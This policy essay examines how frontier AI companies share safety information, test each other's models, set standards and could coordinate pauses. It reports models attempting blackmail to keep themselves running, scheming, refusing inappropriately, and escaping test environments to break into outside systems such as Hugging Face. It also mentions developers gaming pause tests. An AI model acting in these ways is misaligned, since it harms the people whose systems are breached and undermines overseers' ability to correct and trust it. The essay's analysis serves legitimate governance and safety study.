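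Commercial protection explains the American companies' focus on copying better than safety does, even if stopping the copying also makes the public somewhat safer. The companies would still want to stop a copy that kept every safeguard, because it would take their customers. If a rival built an equally capable model without copying and released it with no safeguards, it would be as dangerous as a copy without safeguards, but sharing lists of fraudulent accounts would do nothing about it.

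Distillation fits the wording of the agreement, which treats unauthorised access to models as a threat. But the Forum's May brief, published five weeks after Bloomberg's story, doesn't mention distillation. A bill by the US senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would cover both purposes. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), it would shield companies from competition law when they share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, or Chinese companies' attempts to extract data.

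The campaign is good evidence that fierce competitors can exchange sensitive information when the same outsiders are costing them all money. It is weak evidence that they would admit their own failures to one another, because an admission would help the group but hurt the company that made it. The campaign may also make it harder to extend the channel to Chinese developers. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China's government has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, and a Chinese developer has little reason to send safety warnings to a group that is tracking its accounts.

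### Published research and the AI Safety Fund

Openly published research avoids this problem. It reaches developers in every country, and academics with no stake in the result can check it for mistakes. Attackers can read it too, so cybersecurity specialists often publish the general lesson and share the working details only within a smaller group. AI developers could divide their findings similarly.

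The Forum also pays outsiders to do research. Its AI Safety Fund started in 2023 with about $10 million and has since grown to $12 million. Biology has been a priority, and in June 2025 the Forum published an update on grants for research into risks where AI and biology meet. It announced more grantees that December. One grant produced a 322-question virology test, which was a good use of shared funding because every developer needs such a test and can use it once it exists, but none gains much by paying for it alone.

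A grant can't buy everything a researcher needs. Someone studying how a model came to behave badly may want its training records or an early version of it, which only the developer can supply. Member companies also support the organisation that chooses who studies the dangers of their products, which is an awkward relationship. And $12 million spread over several projects and years would pay for few experiments on the largest models.

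Researchers from different companies also sometimes write papers together. In one project, members of a fellowship programme at Anthropic worked with researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a model to choose between two principles it was supposed to follow, and gave them to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models often made very different choices, even when they came from the same company. The scenarios also exposed contradictions and ambiguities in the documents developers write to specify how a model should behave.

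A developer can fix that kind of document without revealing how it trains its models, so the subject suits joint work. The project also covered models from xAI, whose products were outside the Forum's sharing agreement.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, competitors OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company compared the results with those of its own models. Both switched off some of the filters around their models so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

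OpenAI (2025) tested whether a model put its operator's rules ahead of a user's attempts to override them, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or schemed, meaning that it pursued a goal by deceiving people. Anthropic's methods were more exploratory. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of its half of the work, Claude-based agents generated thousands of simulated conversations. Another agent investigated each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time. Researchers also built fictional situations by hand in which a model could do something harmful, such as leaking documents or blackmailing someone.

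| Model | In OpenAI's tests | In Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Followed operators' rules very well; schemed more when it reasoned before answering | Resisted most misuse; sometimes endorsed users' delusions; most likely, by a small margin, to report wrongdoing on its own initiative |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Followed operators' rules very well; among the least likely to scheme | About as cautious as o3 over misuse; refused inappropriately less than 1% of the time |
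| o3 | Resisted jailbreaks better than the Claude models; among the least likely to scheme | Better behaved than Opus 4 on most measures; refused inappropriately in about 4% of extreme cases |
| o4-mini | Resisted jailbreaks better than the Claude models; did poorly on scheming | Much more willing to help with harmful requests; fairly good at sabotage for its general ability |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Followed operators' rules less reliably than the Claude models | Much more willing to help with harmful requests; GPT-4.1 sometimes endorsed users' delusions |

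Every model Anthropic tested would attempt blackmail to keep itself running if the scenario gave it a strong motive and a clear opportunity. Anthropic's researchers still weren't acutely worried that any of the models would cause a catastrophe through sabotage or loss of control. They were more concerned about misuse and about models that told users what they wanted to hear.

The results for o4-mini are the best argument for the exercise. Anthropic found that o4-mini would often help with simulated drug synthesis or attack planning after a more or less direct request. OpenAI's jailbreak tests alone would have made it look safer than Claude, because it was harder to trick. Each company had built its tests around the failures it worried about, so the other's tests were likely to find something different.

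Neither set of results ranks the two companies' models fairly. In one test, OpenAI's staff reused many attacks on Claude that they had found using OpenAI's own models, and Claude may have had different weaknesses. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the conversations, and ran many tests in a text format that may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Both companies used artificial situations, which show what a model might do under pressure but not how often it does so for ordinary customers.

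The exercise also came too late to keep any of the six models off the market if one proved dangerous, though it could help improve later models. Customers were already using all six, and OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5, by the time the companies published their findings on 27 August.

Cooperation between the two companies was fragile too. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that soon after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models in a dispute over terms of use, though both companies denied that this was connected to the tests.

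OpenAI and Anthropic have apparently not repeated it. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the story, describes the draft as a legally binding agreement under which each company would have had access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. Lawyers for both sides discussed it earlier in the year. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a report that the companies then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

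### Why knowledge stays inside companies

Ehsan, an investment writer, suggests the lawyers may have been put off because a tester learns things about a rival's model that are normally trade secrets. The tester also collects the model's answers, which can be used for distillation. The draft's promise not to keep data seems meant to address that fear.

Liability is another deterrent. Once a competitor has warned a company in writing that its model is dangerous, the company can no longer plead ignorance if it releases the model and somebody gets hurt. Musk, who has proposed cross-testing himself, thinks the liability in such a case "would be enormous". That could make warnings more effective by giving recipients a strong reason to act on them. It could equally persuade companies not to ask for warnings, since they can avoid a written record by staying out of a voluntary scheme.

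Research that improves safety can also improve the product. Engineers developed training from human feedback partly to make models do what people intended, and this training helped turn the models into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use. OpenAI concluded from the joint exercise that its reasoning models generally behaved best, and it also values reasoning for making models more capable. If OpenAI taught Anthropic a better way to train models to reason, Anthropic's next model might be both safer and more competitive.

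Even a list of attacks can reveal which skills a rival's model has. But information about jailbreaks and fraudulent accounts overlaps much less with capabilities research than information about training methods does. Companies will therefore find it easiest to share defences against outsiders, and hardest to share the techniques that give a model the right goals. Sharing those defences addresses a good part of the danger if the main danger is misuse, but if it is loss of control, the most valuable knowledge may be what companies are least willing to share.

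Even a well-meaning company has a security reason to limit what it shares. Suppose each organisation that holds a dangerous file has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then 11% with 6 holders, 22% with 12 and 98% with 200. The 2% figure is invented, but each added member makes a leak more likely, which explains why the Forum began with a small group. However, companies left out also have customers to protect, and they would miss information that could help them do so.

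Members may also free ride by using others' warnings without sending their own. For example, each of the Frontier Model Forum's six members might be able to prepare one warning, which takes the sender 1 unit of effort and is worth 2 to each of the others. If all six contribute, each receives 10 and spends 1, for a gain of 9. A member that sends nothing while the rest contribute gains 10, but if no member contributes, they all gain nothing. Members can discourage free riding by cutting off a company that never contributes, but its users would then lose the protection too. Staff who know each other and expect to need help later may be a better safeguard, and the Forum describes sharing as heavily dependent on trust.

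A warning also helps only if the company that receives it acts on it. Its engineers must reproduce the problem on a model with different training, persuade managers that it deserves attention, fix it and make sure that the fix hasn't damaged anything else. Outsiders rarely see any of this. After the joint exercise, OpenAI said GPT-5 had improved on several of the weaknesses Anthropic had found. But OpenAI was already working on most of them and launched GPT-5 weeks before the results came out, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the exercise changed.

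Acting on some findings means giving something up. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more of them but also made up more facts. If a developer trained its model to admit ignorance more often, the model would also answer fewer questions, and customers who wanted an answer could switch to a competitor that had read the same report but left its own model unchanged.

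## Setting common safety standards

A common standard would require both companies to make the change, so neither would lose customers to the other by making it. However, standards usually begin as habits rather than as obligations.

Outside testing before release, for example, starts as a shared practice when a few developers invite outsiders to examine their new models. It becomes a written commitment when those developers publicly promise to continue. The promise becomes a testable requirement once it is specific enough for an outsider to check. Developers might, for instance, have to give approved testers the finished model, without its filters, for four weeks before release. A consequence, such as a fine or a blocked release, then deters developers from breaking the requirement.

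A company can quietly drop a practice when it is busy if it never promised to keep it. Breaking a promise is embarrassing if anyone notices, and precise wording makes a breach easier to notice. But embarrassment is a weak penalty, and most of the instruments companies have accepted since 2023 go no further than written commitments.

| Instrument | How far it has come | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
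| White House commitments, 2023 | Written commitment, mostly in general terms | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Written commitment with one dated task | Bad publicity |
| Frontier safety frameworks, from 2023 | Written commitment, testable in parts | The company judges itself, unless a law applies |
| California's SB 53, in force from 2026 | Legal duty to follow one's own framework | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
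| White House Accord, September 2026 | Written commitment, with dates added in December | No legal penalty |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Written commitment without dates | No common limits to enforce |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Would write testable requirements | Undecided |

Formal international standards take longer to develop. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, describes them as documents that experts draft by consensus, that a recognised body approves, and that committees review every few years. They record practices that industries have developed over decades. Frontier AI developers have had about three years to develop theirs, and their models change within months. This gives the companies a good reason to write their own rules in the meantime, but it also means that nobody has much experience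 of which rules work.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models before release, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them has the model. The companies also committed to letting outsiders report flaws, labeling AI-generated content, publishing each model's abilities and limits, and researching social harms and benefits.

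Eight more companies signed that September. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in 2024, which brought the total to sixteen.

The commitments were too vague to settle whether a company had kept them. A developer could claim to have arranged outside testing whether it hired two consultants for a weekend or fifty specialists for two months. Several of the commitments also applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market.

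The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. The signatories included xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and a few more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to explain in it what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

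The commitment was nominally a conditional pause for American and Chinese developers, but each company chose its own threshold, measured its own risk and decided whether its safeguards were sufficient. Two companies could therefore build equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions about whether to pause, without either breaking the commitment.

In an early dispute over the Seoul commitments, no organisation had the authority to decide whether a company had broken them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety documentation only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of violating the commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and the model stayed on sale.

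### How frontier safety frameworks work

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By the end of 2025, the testing organisation METR counted twelve companies with such a policy, so several Seoul signatories had missed the deadline by most of a year.

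The frameworks share a basic procedure. The developer picks a danger, such as biological weapons, and describes a model ability that would make it much worse. For example, one threshold in OpenAI's 2025 framework is the ability to give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The developer then tests its models for signs of that ability. If a model has it, or if the tests can't rule it out, the developer must add safeguards before release. At a higher threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, since a dangerous enough model could cause harm before any customer uses it.

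These policies have affected what companies do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had passed its threshold for help with weapons, so it added stronger filters and better protection against theft. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Because both companies still released their products, the two cases are evidence that such policies can lead to added safeguards, but not that they can stop a release.

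The policies are also hard to compare. Companies use different names for their danger levels, place the thresholds differently and choose their own tests, so one company's second-highest level may have no equivalent in a rival's framework. A common standard could fix this fairly easily by giving all members the same thresholds and tests.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, roughly estimates how much companies could improve their frameworks by copying each other. It scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from the risk management of other dangerous industries, with results ranging from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would score 52%.

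A standards body could therefore achieve a good deal by persuading each member to adopt what another member already does. But even the combined framework would meet only about half of the criteria, and the study scores what the documents contain, so a company could score well and still ignore its own policy.

### Whether companies kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, looks for public evidence that the sixteen companies kept the eight promises of 2023. The researchers broke the promises into a detailed scoring guide and scored each company against it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was only a little over half.

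The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies got zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise. The company may still have protected its models, since firms have sound reasons not to publish the details of their security. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making public commitments also publish proof that others can verify.

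The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, is broader. For its December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, including their frameworks, their tests for dangerous abilities, the harms their current products cause and their plans for controlling much more capable systems. The institute collected public documents and sent the companies a questionnaire. The table shows the overall grades next to those from July 2025.

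| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D− |

No company earned better than a D in December for its planning to control far more capable systems. The institute organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, so readers may suspect it of grading harshly. The grades also depend on the panel's judgement, and a different panel might well have moved a company by half a grade. But the gap between the three leaders and the rest is much larger than that and appears in both editions.

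The three companies planning a standards body together are also the top three in that table. They would probably find it easier than the others to meet a standard close to their present practice. Most of the improvement would have to come from companies that have shown less interest, or from making the leaders do considerably more than they do now.

### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Several frameworks allow a company to lower its safeguards if a competitor doesn't match them. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than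 the rival's.

Google DeepMind's framework also states that some safeguards benefit society much less if other developers don't adopt them. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival was about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge how dangerous the situation was and press the US government to act.

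The argument that a company's safeguards do less good when its rivals lack them is fairly persuasive for misuse. If anyone can get help with a weapon from one company's model, refusals by the other models protect fewer people. The argument doesn't work for loss of control. Every badly controlled system is a separate chance of disaster, so a rival's carelessness gives a company no safety reason to be careless too. If one company's model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a second model with the same independent risk raises the chance of at least one catastrophe to 19%.

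These clauses can also let the least careful developer set the level of safeguards for everyone. Suppose three companies have safeguards of strength 8 on an invented scale of 10, and a fourth releases an equally capable model with safeguards of strength 3. The three could each drop to 4, halving their protection, and still keep a promise to be more protective than the fourth.

Defenders of escape clauses can reply that a promise without one isn't believable, because a company would abandon the promise once keeping it threatened the business. Anthropic's history gives this reply some support. Its 2023 policy required the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures failed to keep up. Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, removed that commitment.

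Anthropic's new text separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the most demanding safeguards are in the second part. Anthropic has replaced its promise to stop with published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could achieve the highest levels of security alone.

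Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in his November essay that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise depends on the company's own opinion, whereas the old one was tied to a stated condition that outsiders could at least try to check. He now proposes legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits of every frontier developer.

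Supporters of a halt can cite Anthropic's policy change as proof that voluntary restraint doesn't last when companies compete. Supporters of a consortium can reply that it proves this only for a company acting alone, and that a joint promise would remove Anthropic's stated reason for withdrawing. They would still have to explain what happens when a strong developer refuses to join, because the members would then face the problem that led Anthropic to change its policy.

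California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still amend its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so it can weaken a commitment without penalty before acting against it. The fine is also tiny for these firms. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

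### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a joint standards body goes back to 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a US-led organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He based the idea on FINRA, the self-regulator of US brokers. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because the tests would need highly paid experts and a great deal of computing power.

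The three companies were already discussing the idea when Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They initially wanted the government to take part. The White House considered a body combining public and private oversight, and officials drafted an executive order to create it. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's later reporting, says the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

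So the companies' plan to operate without government oversight was partly the government's choice. They have tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. It would have four main jobs:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the promises that companies have already made into specific standards of practice
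- setting the qualifications for independent auditors of models and laboratories

The third job would extend the existing commitments the most. In 2023, companies promised outside testing without saying how much. SAFA could decide how long testers have, which version of a model they see and what they may publish. It would also set the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier and therefore need an evaluation.

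The working group hasn't settled whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this work. Some members of the group doubt that the centre has enough resources to test increasingly complicated models and want to add to its existing tests. Two testers could be useful because the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 showed how easily one set of tests can miss problems that another finds. But a developer could then advertise the more flattering result, unless both bodies publish their findings.

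The group has discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed President Biden's science office; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies have approached Krishnan about the top job. He left the White House in June 2026 and was previously a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Other candidates had not heard from the group, and some may no longer be under consideration.

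The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who advises the government's testing centre. Either would bring technical credibility, but Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so SAFA would have to decide how he could help set rules for OpenAI's models.

Nobody has explained what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules. A private body can expel a member, publish its findings or withhold a certificate. Expulsion matters only if membership is valuable, for example because large customers, insurers or government buyers require it. FINRA has this advantage because US law requires most brokers to join. Unless SAFA gains a similar advantage, a developer that expects to fail a test can leave with little consequence.

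The founders hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and in early December it was still a plan. Stan places it in a week when many others were also asking for standards. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, and a day later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards. Microsoft, which isn't one of the three founders, made its own proposals in October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026).

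### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, five days after news of SAFA's name broke, a larger group of companies made promises directly to President Trump. Their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on behalf of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Later White House statements list xAI as SpaceX. Zuckerberg and Huang signed, although they had opposed the earlier plan for a public-private regulator.

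*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This includes making sure models don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved.

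Recent failures explain the attention to hacking. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment. OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own.

The layers are sensible because each can catch a different failure. An internal team knows the systems best, but its managers can overrule it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from the safety staff and the auditor would make such warnings harder to dismiss, if its members are willing to confront the chief executive.

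The accord initially contained no deadlines. Trump's AI task force, which adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines with them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

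These dates make part of the accord testable, because anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. Judging the auditor's quality will be much harder, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The January standards are also internal, so unless the six companies coordinate, each could meet the deadline with a different minimum standard.

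SAFA is supposed to decide who is qualified to audit a frontier developer, but the companies have to hire their auditors by the end of December, probably before SAFA exists. If it later sets demanding qualifications, some signatories' auditors may not meet them, so SAFA's three founders would have a reason to prefer qualifications that their own auditors already meet.

A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The text allows that the government may later turn the measures into law, but it creates no new regulatory requirement. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

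The president can still pressure a company informally, because all six want things from the government, such as contracts, export permission or friendly regulation. This pressure could make the accord stronger than its wording suggests. It could also make enforcement depend on which companies the administration likes, so signatories couldn't predict what would count as a breach.

The accord and SAFA could still complement each other. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which brings Meta, Nvidia and xAI into a discussion the other three have been having by themselves. SAFA could supply the detailed rules that the accord lacks. Neither arrangement yet includes an agreed penalty.

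### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents.

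The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken it. A developer that released a model without outside testing could say that testing wasn't appropriate in that case. The promise about alerts is more useful. It could extend warnings beyond the Frontier Model Forum's six members, if the signatories agree on what counts as a serious incident and whom to tell.

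OpenAI and Anthropic have now joined the accord and the Paris Call while helping to plan SAFA. All three involve outside examination of models, and a company could satisfy them with one good audit or three weak ones. Overlapping promises also make it easier for a company that has broken one to point to another it has kept.

### The charge of self-serving rules

Critics object that companies shouldn't write the rules for their own products. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel". Others worry that SAFA would make it harder for competitors to enter the market, especially those that let anyone download their models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) asks who would choose the watchdogs if the companies build the oversight system themselves.

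Even a well-intentioned standard can favour large firms. The cost of a thorough test depends mainly on the model, so smaller companies will usually spend a larger share of their revenue on it. A hypothetical $5 million audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year and 10% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million.

The founders could also write rules that require little more than they already do. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up a new organisation that may do little about the underlying problem.

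OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, defends the project by pointing to airlines, which compete for passengers but help one another with safety. "It's better to try to work together to prioritize safety," he said, according to Claims Journal. He added that OpenAI would support bipartisan legislation against catastrophic risks. The companies can fairly say that they asked for government involvement first and officials told them to begin without it. They can also say that few people outside the leading developers know how to test these models and few other organisations could pay for the work.

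SAFA's expected scope also suggests that it is not a cartel meant to burden competitors. Meta and most developers of downloadable models would probably be outside its first round of evaluations, so the early costs would fall mainly on the founders. A cartel would more likely start with its competitors. But SAFA would also set the capability threshold at which a model needs an evaluation. If that threshold stays fixed while AI improves, smaller developers will cross it within a year or two and have to meet standards that their largest competitors wrote.

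## Agreements to slow or pause under set conditions

A developer can meet a safety standard and keep building, but under a coordinated pause it may have to stop training its own model because a rival's model failed a test. This is about the most a consortium could ask of its members, and no group of frontier developers had agreed to it by early December 2026. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out a plan for such a pause, and companies are now arguing about many of the questions it left open.

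### The five steps

1. Testers examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to design a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models of their own.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, investigates why it failed, makes it safer and adds controls on its use.
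5. Developers resume work only once they reach an agreed safety threshold.

Besides pausing training, developers would hold back similar models from release, restrict access to those already in use and stop publishing research that could help others build them. Nobody can restrict access to a model once outsiders have downloaded its weights, so members would have to stop releasing the weights of frontier models.

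Crossing a danger threshold starts the pause, and reaching the safety threshold ends it. Alaga and Schuett suggest making the safety threshold the stricter of the two, with harder and more varied tests, but they don't put a number on either. The trigger has to be sensitive enough to catch dangerous models without stopping the industry over trifles. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", though the experts probably disagree a good deal about what counts as sufficiently dangerous.

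### Four ways to run it

The steps stay the same in all four versions of the scheme, but different people carry them out.

| | Voluntary | Contract between developers | Shared auditor | Required by law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Developers or outsiders | An auditor | The auditor | An auditor |
| Who tells other developers | The developer, by publishing its results | The developer | The auditor | The regulator |
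| Who checks that they pause | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | The other developers | The auditor | The regulator |
| Who lifts the pause | Each developer for itself | The developers together | The auditor | The regulator |

The voluntary version is the easiest to start, because it is close to what developers already do. It is also the easiest to ignore.

Under a contract, a developer that breaks its promise owes a penalty. Courts often can't force a company to keep such a promise, so the size of the penalty matters. If continuing development is worth $2 billion to a developer and the penalty is $500 million, it has a strong reason to continue and pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggest large penalties tied to revenue. Direct promises between rivals also raise questions under competition law. Alternatively, each company could make its promise to the Frontier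 Model Forum as a condition of membership, and the Forum would pass on news of a failed test.

Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor particularly promising. One auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to everyone and would have less reason than a developer to pass a doubtful model. But developers would give one organisation the power to cost them billions of dollars. If they each hired a different auditor instead, the thresholds might differ, and a company that had fallen behind might want a failed test so that it could catch up during the pause. A company in the lead might also trigger a pause dishonestly to hold its competitors back.

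Some supporters of conditional pauses eventually want the law to require them, because only then would an elected government take part in the decision. But laws take time to pass, and companies may lobby to weaken them. A regulator is also likely to enforce them leniently under a government that favours the industry.

### One failed test, from start to finish

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have hired the same auditor, and a fourth, Dogwood, has refused to join. The three developers' contracts set the danger threshold at four successful break-ins in 20 attempts on a well-defended practice network, with no human help. In March, the auditor tests a model that Alder has half trained, and it breaks in seven times.

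The auditor decides that this is a failure, but Alder can dispute how the auditor ran the test. It might argue that the practice network was easier to attack than a real one. If the contract allows an appeal before the pause begins, Alder keeps training until the appeal is decided. A rule that companies pause first and appeal afterwards would prevent this, but it would also cause some needless pauses.

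The auditor then tells Birch and Cedar which ability caused the failure. Birch is training a model of about the same size on similar data, so it stops. Cedar's model is smaller and has a different design. Cedar would lose months of work if its model counts as similar, but gain months on its rivals if it doesn't. Alaga and Schuett leave the definition of "similar" to later research. The scheme is probably most likely to stall over this definition, because Cedar has a strong incentive to argue that its model is different and credible technical grounds for doing so.

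Alder's engineers isolate the model and trace much of its skill to a collection of hacking exercises in the training data. They retrain it without those exercises and add software that watches for suspicious requests. Alder can resume only if the model tries to break in 60 times and never succeeds. A model that still succeeds 5% of the time would pass a test of 20 attempts about 36% of the time, but a test of 60 only about 5% of the time. In June, Alder's model breaks in twice, so the pause continues. In August it never succeeds, and the auditor lets Alder resume.

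Birch has meanwhile waited five months for a competitor to repair its model, and wants to resume as soon as its own model passes. If the auditor agrees, Alder will finish last, and next time it may be tempted to train a model that does badly on the test without being any safer. Secret test questions would make that harder. The auditor must also check that Alder sells the same model that passed. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in 2023 differed from the one that outsiders had examined.

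Dogwood has been training all summer.

### From a proposal to company policy

In June 2026, Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark, made the idea part of a leading company's public position. Anthropic said it expected to slow down if other developers verifiably did so, but it did not promise to. Its expectation depended on systems for checking other developers, which don't exist yet. The essay's firm commitments were to do research, hold discussions with other companies and the public, and help build these systems.

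OpenAI had taken a different position a day earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* quotes OpenAI's view that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab". OpenAI wanted democratic governments to set the rules. This is a fair point about who has the right to decide, but it left OpenAI free to continue at full speed until a government acted.

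In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei later gave this swarm attack and the start of recursive self-improvement as his two reasons for pacing.

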